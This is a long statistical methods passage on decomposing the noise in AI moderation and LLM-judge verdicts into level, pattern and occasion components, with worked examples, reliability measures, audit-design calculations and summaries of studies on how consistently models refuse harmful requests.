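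Three of the five parts measure noise. The variance of the model effects is level noise², the variance of the case-by-model effects is stable pattern noise², and the variance of the residuals is occasion noise². The case effect is wanted variation, but it also includes any mistake that all the models share. *Why do reviewers disagree?* analyzes 134,000 reviews of grant applications and finds that most of the disagreement was pattern and occasion noise, not level noise.

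### Three models and four posts

Suppose three models judge four posts, and the investigator knows each model's exact chance of returning "violation" on each post.

| | Post A | Post B | Post C | Post D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Model 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Model 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| All models | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

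The three models are the whole system here, as if the platform assigned each post to one of them at random.

**Level noise.** The models' averages differ from the grand mean of 0.5 by +0.1, −0.1 and 0. The average of the squared differences is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0)/3 = 0.0067.

**Stable pattern noise.** Model 1 is stricter than average by 0.1, and post C has an average of 0.3, so the prediction for Model 1 on post C is 0.4. The actual chance is 0.6, which leaves a case-by-model effect of +0.2. The same subtraction gives the other eleven effects.

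| | Post A | Post B | Post C | Post D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Model 2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

The squares add up to 0.20, and dividing by twelve gives 0.0167.

**Occasion noise.** A verdict with chance *p* of being 1 differs from its average by 1 − *p* when it is 1 and by *p* when it is 0. The variance is the average of the squares of these differences, weighted by how often each occurs, which equals *p*(1 − *p*). For Model 1 on post B, that is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The average of the twelve values is 1.34 / 12 = 0.1117.

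System noise² is the sum of the three: 0.0067 + 0.0167 + 0.1117 = 0.135. The post averages in the bottom row of the first table provide a quick check. A verdict from a randomly assigned model is 1 or 0, and its chance of being 1 is the post's average, *p*, so its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0, 0.24, 0.21 and 0.09 for the four posts, which also averages 0.135. The case effects have a variance of 0.115, and adding this to system noise² gives 0.25, the variance of any set of verdicts that is half ones and half zeros.

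The square root of 0.135 is 0.37, but a standard deviation means little for a verdict that can only be 0 or 1, so a disagreement rate is easier to interpret. Suppose we draw two verdicts on the same post, choosing the model at random each time. The chance that one is 1 and the other 0, in either order, is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Averaged over the four posts, this chance is twice the system noise², or 27%. Doubling each component of system noise² shows that 1.3 percentage points come from level noise, 3.3 from stable pattern noise and 22.3 from occasion noise.

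### Estimating the components from a limited number of runs

In a real audit, the investigator has only a limited number of runs and must estimate each chance from the share of runs that came out as violations. Model 1's true chance of flagging post C is 0.6, but if it flags the post in four runs out of five, the estimate is 0.8. These sampling errors make the models look more different from one another than they are. For example, three copies of Model 1, each run five times on the four posts, would appear to have a stable pattern noise² of about 0.01 on average, when the true value is zero.

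The investigator therefore has to subtract the leftover occasion noise. In the table below, *M* is the number of models, *N* the number of posts, *R* the number of runs per model and post, and *q* an observed rate. The last column shows the results if ten runs produced exactly the rates in the example (ten violations out of ten for Model 1 on post A, eight on post B and so on).

| Component | First calculate | Then correct | Ten runs |
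|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion noise² | The average of *q*(1 − *q*) over all pairs of model and post | Multiply by *R*/(*R* − 1) | 0.1241 |
| Level noise² | The average squared model effect | Subtract occasion noise² × (*M* − 1)/(*MNR*) | 0.0046 |
| Stable pattern noise² | The average squared case-by-model effect | Subtract occasion noise² × (*M* − 1)(*N* − 1)/(*MNR*) | 0.0105 |
| System noise² | | Add the three corrected components | 0.1391 |

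*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction for level noise to a fixed panel of models that grade other models' answers. This correction shrinks as the number of posts grows, because chance errors on different posts cancel out in a model's average. The correction for stable pattern noise barely changes with more posts and shrinks only with more runs per post. With five runs per post, the uncorrected figure in the example would average 0.028 instead of 0.017, and with a thousand posts the excess would be even larger.

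Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how large this error can be. He compared pairs of models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with five answers per problem. Without a correction, his estimate of how much the lasting difference between two models varied across problems was off by about 70%, even when he resampled the data to 2,000 problems.

Wang also warns against the common shortcut of rerunning the whole test several times and measuring how much the overall score varies. In moderation, the equivalent would be to compare the share of posts flagged in each run. That share can stay the same even if the model flags different posts each time. Even when the runs are independent and the shortcut is valid on average, it discards information about individual questions. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions with five runs each, the estimate from overall scores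 had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

With one run per post, *R* − 1 is zero and the first correction cannot be calculated. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) used three runs because a single run cannot separate the interaction from the residual. The national survey of judges could not separate the two either. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared seven language models' scores for the same material, but its variance model has the same limitation because it has no term for reruns. It attributes 33.4% of the variance to systematic differences between providers and 32.2% to the residual. The first figure is level noise, but the second combines stable pattern noise with occasion noise in unknown proportions.

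Subtraction can also produce a negative variance estimate when the true value is close to zero. Such estimates are usually reported as zero, although the study of depression ratings used the negative values to calculate the other components and set them to zero only in the final report. A reported zero does not mean there is no variation. Zhu and colleagues got zeros for the variation between repeated answers from two of their five models, and interpreted this variation as negligible compared with the residual noise.

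All these formulas describe only the models and posts in the audit, which suits the forum because it is choosing among three specific models. A researcher who wants to generalize to other models and posts needs different estimators, which divide the sums of squares by *M* − 1 and (*M* − 1)(*N* − 1) and also subtract stable pattern noise from level noise. Applied to the exact chances in the example, they give 0.033 for stable pattern noise² and only 0.0017 for level noise². Level noise falls because part of the apparent difference in strictness is pattern noise. With just four posts, an unusual reaction to one of them noticeably moves a model's average, an effect that a longer list of posts would have averaged out.

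### The base rate, and posts near the threshold

The average of a set of yes-or-no verdicts determines how much they vary, which is not true of the lengths of prison sentences. If the share of verdicts that find a violation, called the *base rate*, is *p*, the total variance is exactly *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.25 at a base rate of 50% but only 0.029 at 3%. A platform may therefore find less noise in its spam queue than in its harassment queue only because violations are rarer in the spam queue.

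The base rate determines the total variation in verdicts, but not how it divides into variation between questions and variation between runs of the same question. *New Report* (2026), in which the US standards agency NIST announces a guide to statistical models for AI tests, gives an example. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of questions, one about tables of data and the other about logical fallacies. On the table questions, the models answered any single question more consistently, but their performance varied more from question to question. Temperature can also change the division. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, Wang found that raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 increased variation between runs and reduced variation between questions, while the total stayed about the same.

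Posts near the threshold account for most of the noise. In the example, posts B and C contribute 83% of the system noise² and post A contributes none. The results therefore depend heavily on how many such posts the investigator includes. Suppose the forum adds 36 harmless posts that all three models always allow.

| | Four posts | Forty posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of violations | 50% | 5% |
| Level noise² | 0.0067 | 0.00007 |
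| Stable pattern noise² | 0.0167 | 0.0023 |
| Occasion noise² | 0.1117 | 0.0112 |
| System noise² | 0.1350 | 0.0135 |
| Chance that two verdicts differ | 27% | 2.7% |

The models treat the original four posts as before, yet system noise² falls to a tenth of its earlier value and level noise² to a hundredth. Level noise² falls further because the easy posts shrink the gaps between the models' overall violation rates to a tenth, and those gaps are squared. The ratio of stable pattern noise² to level noise² rises from 2.5 to 34. So a finding that models "mostly differ in pattern, not in level" may depend more on the number of easy posts than on the models.

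A model can be more lenient than other models on one set of cases and stricter on another. Zhu and colleagues had five models grade answers on two tests, one of general conversation and one of mental health support. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient grader on the first test and one of the harshest on the second. An audit should therefore report both the noise components and the disagreement rate for each group of posts as well as for all traffic.

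### Linear and logistic models

The crossed model above is linear, so it adds and subtracts probabilities directly and can predict impossible values. All three models flag post A every time, but because Model 1 is stricter than average by 0.1, the linear model predicts that it will flag the post with a probability of 1.1. The linear model counts the 0.1 shortfall as stable pattern noise, which is why the second table gives Model 1 a case-by-model effect of −0.1 for post A.

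A *logistic* model avoids impossible predictions by adding up effects on the log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*):

log-odds of a violation = grand mean + case effect + model effect + case-by-model effect

The log-odds are 0 at a chance of 50% and have no upper or lower limit. Adding 1 to them raises a chance of 50% to 73%, but a chance of 1% only to 2.7%. A model that is stricter by the same amount in log-odds on every post will therefore differ mainly on borderline ones. There is no separate term for the run, because *p* already determines how much the verdicts vary from run to run. To calculate shares of variance, analysts conventionally set this variation at π²/3, or about 3.3, on the log-odds scale.

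The split between level noise and pattern noise depends on whether the analysis uses probabilities or log-odds. Models 1 and 2 have chances of 0.8 and 0.4 on post B, and 0.6 and 0.2 on post C. Their log-odds differ by 1.79 on both posts. They could differ by the same amount on posts A and D, where the chances are so close to 1 or 0 that the gap would hardly show. A logistic analysis therefore treats Model 1 as stricter than Model 2 by a constant amount, and the lasting difference between them is all level noise. A linear analysis splits that difference evenly, with 0.01 for level noise² and 0.01 for stable pattern noise².

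Model 3, by contrast, is more lenient than Model 1 on post C (0.1 against 0.6) but stricter on post D (0.3 against 0.0). No change of scale can remove a reversal like this, so the two models really do differ in pattern. Looking for reversals is a good way to check any claim about stable pattern noise, provided there are enough runs to be sure that a reversal isn't due to chance.

Logistic models work with log-odds, which are infinite for chances of 0 and 1, and five of the twelve chances in the example are 0 or 1. Software deals with this by assuming that the effects follow a bell curve and pulling extreme values toward the middle, so with few runs the results depend heavily on that assumption. Zhu and colleagues kept to a linear model because logistic-type models do not give a simple formula for each component.

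The evidence is mixed on how much linear estimates differ from those of methods designed for yes-or-no data. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compared the two kinds of estimate for the consistency of 15 models, based on right-or-wrong answers to 2,365 questions, and found that they agreed to within 0.05 for 14 of the models. But Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a large difference for safety verdicts, about 94% of which were "safe". The interaction between item and grader made up 44% of the variance in a linear model and 87% in a logistic one. He considers the linear model adequate for base rates between 30% and 70% and recommends a logistic check at extreme rates, which would include most moderation traffic.

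A platform that wants to know how often its users will get inconsistent verdicts should report the linear components, since they convert directly into disagreement rates. The logistic components are more useful to an engineer deciding whether making one model stricter would make its verdicts match another's.

### Flip rate, agreement, kappa and intraclass correlation

Most published studies report one of four simpler measures instead of variance components. Each can be calculated for the example.

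The *flip rate* between two runs of one model is twice its occasion noise². It is 20% for Models 1 and 2 and 27% for Model 3, an average of 22.3%. It does not measure lasting differences between models, and a model that flagged every post would have a flip rate of zero. If a post counts as flipped when any of its runs differs from the others, the average in the example rises to 33.5% with three runs and 53% with ten, although the models have not changed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), which tested a model repeatedly on the same survey questions, sensibly reports both the agreement between pairs of runs and the share of answers that were identical in all three.

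*Percentage agreement* is the share of posts on which two verdicts match. In the example, two different models disagree 29.3% of the time on average. This is more than the 27% above because that figure includes draws that pick the same model twice. A single model disagrees with itself 22.3% of the time, so only the remaining 7 percentage points are due to lasting differences between models. An investigator who ran each model once would see the 29.3% and might well attribute all of it to the choice of model.

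*Cohen's kappa* adjusts agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of posts on which two models would agree if each kept its overall violation rate but assigned its verdicts at random. Model 1 flags 60% of posts and Model 2 flags 40%, so by chance they would both flag 24% (0.6 × 0.4) and both allow 24% (0.4 × 0.6), and agree on 48%.

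| Verdicts compared | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models 1 and 2 | 72% | 48% | 0.46 |
| Models 1 and 3 | 67% | 50% | 0.34 |
| Models 2 and 3 | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Model 1, two runs | 80% | 52% | 0.58 |
| Model 2, two runs | 80% | 52% | 0.58 |
| Model 3, two runs | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |

Model 3 agrees with Model 2 exactly as often as it agrees with itself across runs. The table shows that a kappa of 0.46 between two models can come mostly from verdicts that change between runs, rather than from a serious conflict over the rule. The kappa between models is therefore hard to interpret unless the investigator also reports the kappa between runs of the same model.

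Kappa can also hide level noise. Models 1 and 2 agree slightly less often than Models 2 and 3, but their kappa is slightly higher before rounding (0.462 against 0.460). The difference in their strictness lowers the agreement expected by chance, which raises kappa for a given rate of actual agreement.

The adjustment for chance protects against one effect of the base rate. Two models that each flag a random 3% of posts agree on 94% of them but have a kappa of zero. If each flagged half the posts, the same agreement would give a kappa of 0.88. But kappa still depends on the mix of cases. If every verdict comes from a randomly chosen model, the kappa between two verdicts rises from 0.46 for the original four posts to 0.72 after the forum adds the 36 harmless ones.

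The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the total variance that comes from the cases. In the example it is 0.115/0.25, or 0.46, the same as the last kappa for four posts. It has two common versions, which *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) uses side by side. The absolute-agreement version counts differences in strictness as error, while the consistency version leaves them out because they do not affect how a grader ranks the answers. The two barely differ in the example (0.46 and 0.47), where level noise is small. On the national survey's figures for prison terms, where judges' overall tendencies made up 21% of the variance, they would be 0.45 and 0.57. Strictness affects a platform's users, so an audit of policy decisions should use absolute agreement.

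Researchers often calculate an intraclass correlation for one model from repeated runs. For yes-or-no verdicts, this equals the kappa between two runs, so it would be 0.58 for Model 1. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports values of 0.58 and 0.77 for two small OpenAI models that graded answers to 29 questions 50 times each. Over both graders, 55.3% of the variance in scores lay between questions, which the study attributes to differences in the quality of the answers. This overstates the role of quality, because a single grader's lasting quirks about particular answers also count as differences between questions. Stable pattern noise therefore raises the intraclass correlation. In the example, if Model 3 always flagged post D and never flagged post C, its intraclass correlation would go up, even though it would disagree with the other models about those two posts more consistently.

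A high intraclass correlation between runs also means that rerunning the model adds little new information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured the correlation among ten repeated ratings by the same model. It did this separately for items that were truly correct and truly incorrect, so the correlation mostly reflected the model's tendency to repeat the same errors. The correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings carried only as much information as between one and two independent ratings.

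## Deciding how many cases, models, wordings and repeats an audit needs

The forum's plan of 300 posts and ten runs was a placeholder. To choose better numbers, the forum has to know which sources of variation are large, because more runs won't correct for an unlucky choice of posts, and a model's strictness will affect the results however many posts the forum uses. Generalizability theory, which supplied the crossed model, includes a method for choosing these numbers, called a *decision study*.

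### Projecting a large audit from a small one

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), a study of human and AI scoring in a Chinese-language exam, describes two stages of planning. The investigator first estimates the variance components, then uses them to find the testing conditions that give the least error.

In practice, the first stage is a small pilot in which every model judges every case under every wording, several times over. Messing recommends at least 30 cases, three wordings and five repeats, which comes to 450 calls for one model at one temperature. The second stage needs no new data. The investigator puts the pilot's components into a formula for the error of any larger design. For an average verdict, such as the share of posts that break a rule, the formula is:

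variance of the average = case/*N* + model/*M* + wording/*V* + case-by-model/(*NM*) + case-by-wording/(*NV*) + model-by-wording/(*MV*) + residual/(*NMV*) + run/(*NMVR*)

*N*, *M*, *V* and *R* are the numbers of cases, models, wordings and runs, and each word stands for a variance component. The residual here covers lasting effects specific to one combination of model, case and wording. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the audit's average and the average an unlimited audit would give. Each component's contribution to the total shrinks only when the audit averages over more of whatever causes it, so using ten times as many cases would not change the model term.

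Suppose the forum ran a proper pilot and got the same components as in the three-model example: 0.115 for posts, 0.0067 for level noise², 0.0167 for stable pattern noise² and 0.1117 for occasion noise². The forum will always use the same prompt, so it can ignore the wording terms, and it can collect up to 900 verdicts.

| Posts | Models | Runs | Standard error of the violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
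| 300 | 1 | 3 | 8.5 points |
| 900 | 1 | 1 | 8.3 points |
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 6.0 points |
| 300 | 3 | 1 | 5.2 points |
| 100 | 9 | 1 | 4.5 points |

For 300 posts and three models, the four terms are 0.00038 for posts, 0.00222 for level noise, 0.00002 for pattern noise and 0.00012 for occasion noise. Their sum is about 0.0027, and its square root is 0.052. Level noise is the smallest of the four components before division, but it makes up about 80% of the sum because it is divided only by three, the number of models.

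These figures treat the models as a sample from a wider pool that the forum might have used. If the forum will only ever use these three models and wants their combined rate, testing all three removes the model and case-by-model terms, and the error of the same design falls to 2.3 points. The investigator has to decide which situation applies before doing the calculation, because it can't be determined from the data.

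A forum choosing between two models wants to know the difference between them, which is easier to measure because the differences between posts cancel out when both models judge the same posts. For Models 1 and 2, the variance of the measured difference is (0.04 + 0.20/*R*)/*N*, where 0.04 is how much the lasting gap between the models varies from post to post, and 0.20 is the sum of their squared occasion noise. The standard sample-size formula multiplies the variance for a single post by 7.84 and divides by the square of the gap to give the number of posts needed for an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a gap of 5 percentage points, the forum needs about 750 posts with one run each, or about 190 posts with ten runs each, which takes two and a half times as many verdicts.

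### A safety test with 50,760 verdicts

Messing ran a full decision study on AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons. Four chatbots answered 36 prompts about hazards such as hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, which left 141 pairs of prompt and response after he dropped three refusals. Three graders (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) labeled each pair as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the instructions at three temperatures, with eight repeats of every combination. This took 50,760 calls, and about 94% of the verdicts were "safe".

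The importance of each source depends on whether one looks at a single verdict or at the average of all of them.

| Source of variation | Share of the variance in one verdict | Share of the variance in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Graders' differing reactions to particular items | about 44% | 16.7% |
| Repeats of the same call | 21% | under 0.5% |
| Differences between items within a hazard category | about 18% | 20.8% |
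| Graders' overall strictness | 0.8% | 43.8% |

In the first column, pattern noise is far larger than level noise, meaning that the graders disagreed much more about which items were safe than about how many were. Averaged over 141 items, a grader's odd reactions to particular items mostly cancel out, but its strictness shifts every item in the same direction. The formula therefore divides the pattern component by 141 × 3 and the level component only by 3, which makes the level component the larger of the two.

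Level noise was also larger than its 0.8% share of the variance suggests. Only 6% of the labels were "unsafe", so the total variance was about 0.056, and 0.8% of that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points between graders. That is considerable compared with a rate of 6%.

An earlier version of the paper left the graders' overall strictness out of the projection formula and recommended adding items first. The current version includes it and recommends adding graders first, then items. A platform that wants to know how often users get inconsistent verdicts should still look at the first column, because each user receives a single verdict, not an average.

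Wording mattered mainly because the graders reacted differently to the same change of wording. This interaction made up 12.4% of the variance in the average, even after averaging over five wordings and three graders. The wording's effect on all graders together made up less than 0.5%, and temperature contributed little. In most audits that use a single prompt and a single grader, the interaction term would be 15 times as large as it was here and the strictness term only three times as large, so the interaction would be the larger of the two.

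Messing then projected the standard error and cost of 360 possible designs. His baseline was the common practice of sending all 141 items to one grader, with one wording and no repeats. For the same money, using fewer items and more graders lowered the standard error by 9%. Using three wordings and three graders without repeats lowered it by 49%, at nine times the baseline cost. The full set of five wordings, three graders and eight repeats lowered it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the baseline cost. Beyond roughly 1,000 calls, extra spending reduced the standard error very little.

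### Why adding cases can make a confidence interval less reliable

An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. Its *coverage* is the share of such intervals that contain the true value, which should be 95%. Most investigators calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the verdicts by the square root of the number of cases. This accounts for chance variation in which posts were sampled, but not in which model was chosen.

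Suppose the forum picks one model at random from a wide pool and uses its verdicts to estimate the pool's average violation rate. The results below are based on the components from the example and the assumption that errors follow a bell curve.

| Posts | Ordinary interval | Actual standard error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 9.7 points | 9.5 points | 69% |
| 900 | ± 3.2 points | 8.3 points | 30% |
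| 10,000 | ± 1.0 point | 8.2 points | 9% |

Adding posts narrows the interval around that particular model's rate, which may be 8 points away from the pool's average. The estimate of the pool's average improves slightly, but the interval narrows much faster, so it misses that average more often.

Messing found the same pattern in real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. He had three graders score the answers from 4,676 of these matches under five wordings, and treated the average across all graders and wordings as the true value. Ordinary intervals from one grader and one wording contained the true value as often as they should with 100 matches, but only 79% of the time with 2,000. Intervals that allowed for variation across graders and wordings still contained it at least 95% of the time. On the safety items, ordinary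 intervals from a single combination of grader, wording and temperature contained the overall average 80% of the time.

An ordinary confidence interval is adequate for a narrow question, such as how often one model with one fixed prompt would flag posts from the same source. It does not support claims about "AI moderation" in general or about what a platform could expect after switching models.

If an average has no sensible meaning, widening its interval doesn't help. In another of Messing's tests, graders compared pairs of political texts. Depending on the wording and temperature, Claude Haiku chose the first text in 5% to 15% of cases, GPT-4o in 22% to 34% and Gemini in 55% to 71%. The overall average of 34% describes hardly any of these results. Before calculating any interval, the investigator should find out why the graders disagree. Some may favor whichever text comes second.

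### When repeats are worth the money

More repeats shrink only the last term of the formula, which is already divided by the numbers of cases, models and wordings. So although repeats caused 21% of the variance in a single safety verdict, they had almost no effect on the average. Messing also tried different budgets on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with known answers. Asking everything three times wasted two-thirds of the calls. At large budgets, that plan had twice the error of one that put its budget into more questions first and then more wordings.

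Repeats matter more when the platform needs a reliable score for each post, such as when ranking posts for human review. In the example, the intraclass correlation is 0.46 for single verdicts. Averaging three runs of one model raises it to 0.66, and averaging one run from each of three models raises it to 0.72. The three-model average is more reliable because it averages out some of each model's lasting quirks as well as chance variation. This is also one reason to let several models vote.

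*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend, uses a similar coefficient to decide whether an audit needs more repeats, more models or both. However, the components it reports come from a simplified analysis that treats each combination of model and prompt as one unit, so they can be used to estimate the benefit of adding repeats but not of adding models. The coefficient also leaves out the models' overall level, which is reasonable for a ranking but not for deciding whether to take a post down.

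An audit of noise needs repeats because it cannot measure occasion noise without them. Two runs per post are enough to estimate the average flip rate over many posts. At the example's flip rate of 22%, running 450 posts twice would give a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Measuring how unstable the model's decision is on a single post takes many more runs of that post.

The forum can now use the full rule to compare ways of dividing its 9,000 verdicts. With 300 posts, three models and ten runs, the standard error of the three models' combined violation rate would be 2.0 points. With 1,500 posts and two runs each, it would fall to 0.9 points, and the forum would also measure each model's flip rate slightly more precisely, but each of its five moderators would have to label 1,500 posts instead of 300. A compromise is 500 posts, three models, three wordings and two runs. Its standard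 error is 1.6 points, not counting any variation from wording, and it is the only one of these plans that would let the forum detect an effect of wording.

### How far to trust the pilot

A pilot with three models gives a very rough estimate of how much models in general differ in strictness. If their strictness follows a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true variance runs from about a quarter to 40 times the estimate. Ten models would narrow that to between half and a little over three times the estimate. Using thousands of posts doesn't help, because there are still only three models to compare.

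Testing too few wordings can also give a misleading estimate of reliability. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a simulated grader that always gives an item the same score under the same wording but may change it under another. Rerunning one prompt gives this grader a perfect reliability of 1.000. Testing three wordings on 210 items reveals the inconsistency, but the reliability estimates ranged from 0.667 to 0.988 across the middle 90% of 200 simulated studies. A single study of that size could therefore make the grader look mediocre or nearly perfect.

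Pilots are better at showing where to spend money than at predicting the final error. Messing took 30 items and three wordings from a study in which graders rated political ideology, and used them to project the full study's results. The pilot's 4,050 calls per scoring method cost $16, and the full study's 54,000 cost $75. The projected variance was within 6% of the full result when graders compared pairs of texts, but about 25% too low when they rated texts from 1 to 5. Both pilots correctly identified the largest components of variance. The test was somewhat generous because the pilot's data came from the same study it was predicting.

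A forum that replaces a model should run a new pilot. In simulations, Messing applied components from one type of model to another with a different amount of noise. The estimates were off by 55% to 154%, although the recommended first step was wrong only 9% to 13% of the time. When two options were almost equally good, the recommendation was close to random, but choosing the wrong one then makes little difference.

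Rare violations make the components harder to estimate. In the safety test, most of the information about disagreement came from the roughly 6% of items that were borderline. The item-by-grader share was the largest component on both the linear and the logistic scale, but its size depended heavily on the scale, and also on the graders. When Messing gave 24 of the safety items to three panels, the share was 24% for the original graders, 28% for three open-weight models and 61% for three of the strongest commercial models. He concluded that differences in ability don't explain the disagreement, since the strongest models disagreed most. That is plausible, but if 6% of the 24 items were unsafe, as in the full set, the panels saw only one or two unsafe items, and a few contested items could have produced the whole difference between panels.

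One unusual level of a factor can have a similar effect. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) analyzed 12,933 chatbot answers about 20 brands in eight languages. A separate classifier scored how positive or negative each answer was. The language of the question accounted for 26.5% of the variance in the scores and the brand for 1.5%. Without English, language fell to 5.1% and brand rose to 2.2%. The classifier had scored 591 of 1,620 English answers as negative, compared with 77 of 11,313 in the other seven languages. Of the eight languages, only English was in the classifier's documented sentiment training, so the gap may come more from the classifier than from the answers.

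The brand's larger share is also misleading. Leaving out English reduced the variance between brands by 47% and the total variance by 65%, so the brand's share rose even though the variance between brands fell. An audit should therefore report the variance components as well as their percentage shares, and repeat the analysis with each model, wording or language left out in turn.

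## Measuring how often one model contradicts itself on the same request

Occasion noise is the only component of noise an audit can measure with a single model. To measure it, the investigator sends the same request several times and counts how often the verdict changes. The hard part is keeping everything else the same between runs.

### Rerunning a request

Every run has to use exactly the same prompt and start a new conversation, so that an earlier answer can't affect a later one. The investigator also has to turn off any cache that stores answers to repeated requests, because getting the same stored answer each time would look like perfect consistency.

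The model version also has to stay fixed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tests models that grade answers against a list of criteria. Its requests to one grader, Jev, used a name that always points to the latest version. A separate stability check therefore logged the version behind each of 2,250 requests. The version was the same every time, so an update could not explain the changed verdicts.

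Even a fixed version name doesn't guarantee that a model will behave the same way over time. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems that screen chatbots' inputs and outputs. GPT-5.2 detected 4.3 percentage points fewer harmful requests than in a run about six months earlier, and they could not find out why. They note that the software and hardware running a model can change while its name stays the same. An investigator measuring occasion noise should therefore keep the runs close together in time and go through the whole list of requests once before starting the second pass.

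The next step is to calculate each request's flip rate, which is the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If a model refuses a request in eight runs out of ten, 16 of the 45 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 36%. The average flip rate over all requests is the chance that two runs on the same request disagree.

Comparing only the totals of each run, which Wang warned against, would miss most of this. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes two identical runs in which GPT-5.4 decided which of 1,131 research records to keep for a literature review. The first run kept 493 and the second kept 509. The totals differed by only 16, but the runs gave different decisions on 94 records, or 8.3%, because 39 were kept only in the first run and 55 only in the second. These weren't policy decisions, but totals can hide the same kind of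 disagreement in a moderation test. Waibl and his co-authors ran their moderation tests five times, and GPT-5.2 detected 95.4% of harmful responses, with a margin of 0.3 points between runs. Those figures don't show whether the model missed the same responses each time.

### 876 harmful requests, twenty times each

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) reports label changes for each request. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), all far smaller than frontier models. Each model answered every request at four temperatures with five seeds. A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so a new seed normally produces different random choices. This gave 20 responses per request from each model, or 70,080 in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labeled each response as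 a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 responses. Some of this variation comes from changing the temperature, so the rates within one temperature are a better measure of occasion noise. The table shows the share of requests whose five responses at a given temperature did not all get the same label.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
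|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

As in the three-model example, this kind of rate rises with the number of runs, and it is higher than the chance that two responses to the same request get different labels. We can estimate that chance from Larsen's averages if we assume that each flipped request received only two of the three labels. At temperature 1.0, the estimate is about 6% for Gemma and 12% for Llama.

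The flip rate also depends on the number of labels. With three labels (full compliance, partial help and refusal), 24.9% of requests flipped across all 20 responses, on average over the four models. The rate fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as compliance, and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal. So in more than half of the flips under three labels, the model varied between partial help and refusal but never fully complied.

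### The stability index and what it hides

Larsen summarizes each request with a Safety Stability Index, the share of responses that received the most common label:

index = (number of responses with the most common label) / (number of responses)

With three labels, the index runs from about one third to 1. He calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agree. By that standard, 6.7% of requests were unstable for Gemma and 12.0% for Qwen 2.5.

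The first row below is one of his examples, a request for copyrighted content. The other rows are invented.

| Refusals | Partial help | Full compliance | Index | Chance that two responses differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 7 | 0.55 | 59% |
| 11 | 9 | 0 | 0.55 | 52% |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 1.00 | 0% |

The first two requests have the same index, although the model fully complied with one seven times and never with the other. A model that always complies with harmful requests gets a perfect score. Evaluators should therefore report the refusal rate alongside the index.

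The index also depends on the number of runs. If a model refuses half the time and complies half the time, the index averages about 0.69 with five runs and 0.59 with twenty, because a lopsided split is more likely in a small sample. Larsen's averages within one temperature use five runs, so they aren't comparable with his averages over all twenty. The chance that two responses differ has the same expected value for any number of runs.

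### Which requests flip, and how many runs they need

Most of the instability was in requests about copyright. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found 112 about copyright, of which 89.3% were unstable. The share was 22% for hacking, 20% for misinformation and zero for self-harm. He suggests that training gives models clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. Requests with words such as "bomb" or "kill" also tended to be more stable than others, which fits that explanation.

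The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking. Only 15 requests concerned self-harm, so a true rate of nearly 20% could still have produced no unstable ones. The copyright, hacking and misinformation figures add up to about 132 unstable requests, but the highest total Larsen reports for any one model is 125. Even so, the gap between copyright and self-harm is far too large for either problem to explain.

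Larsen also estimated how many runs an evaluator needs to find a request's most common label. He drew smaller samples from Llama's responses and checked how often their majority label matched the full set's.

| Temperature | One run | Three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

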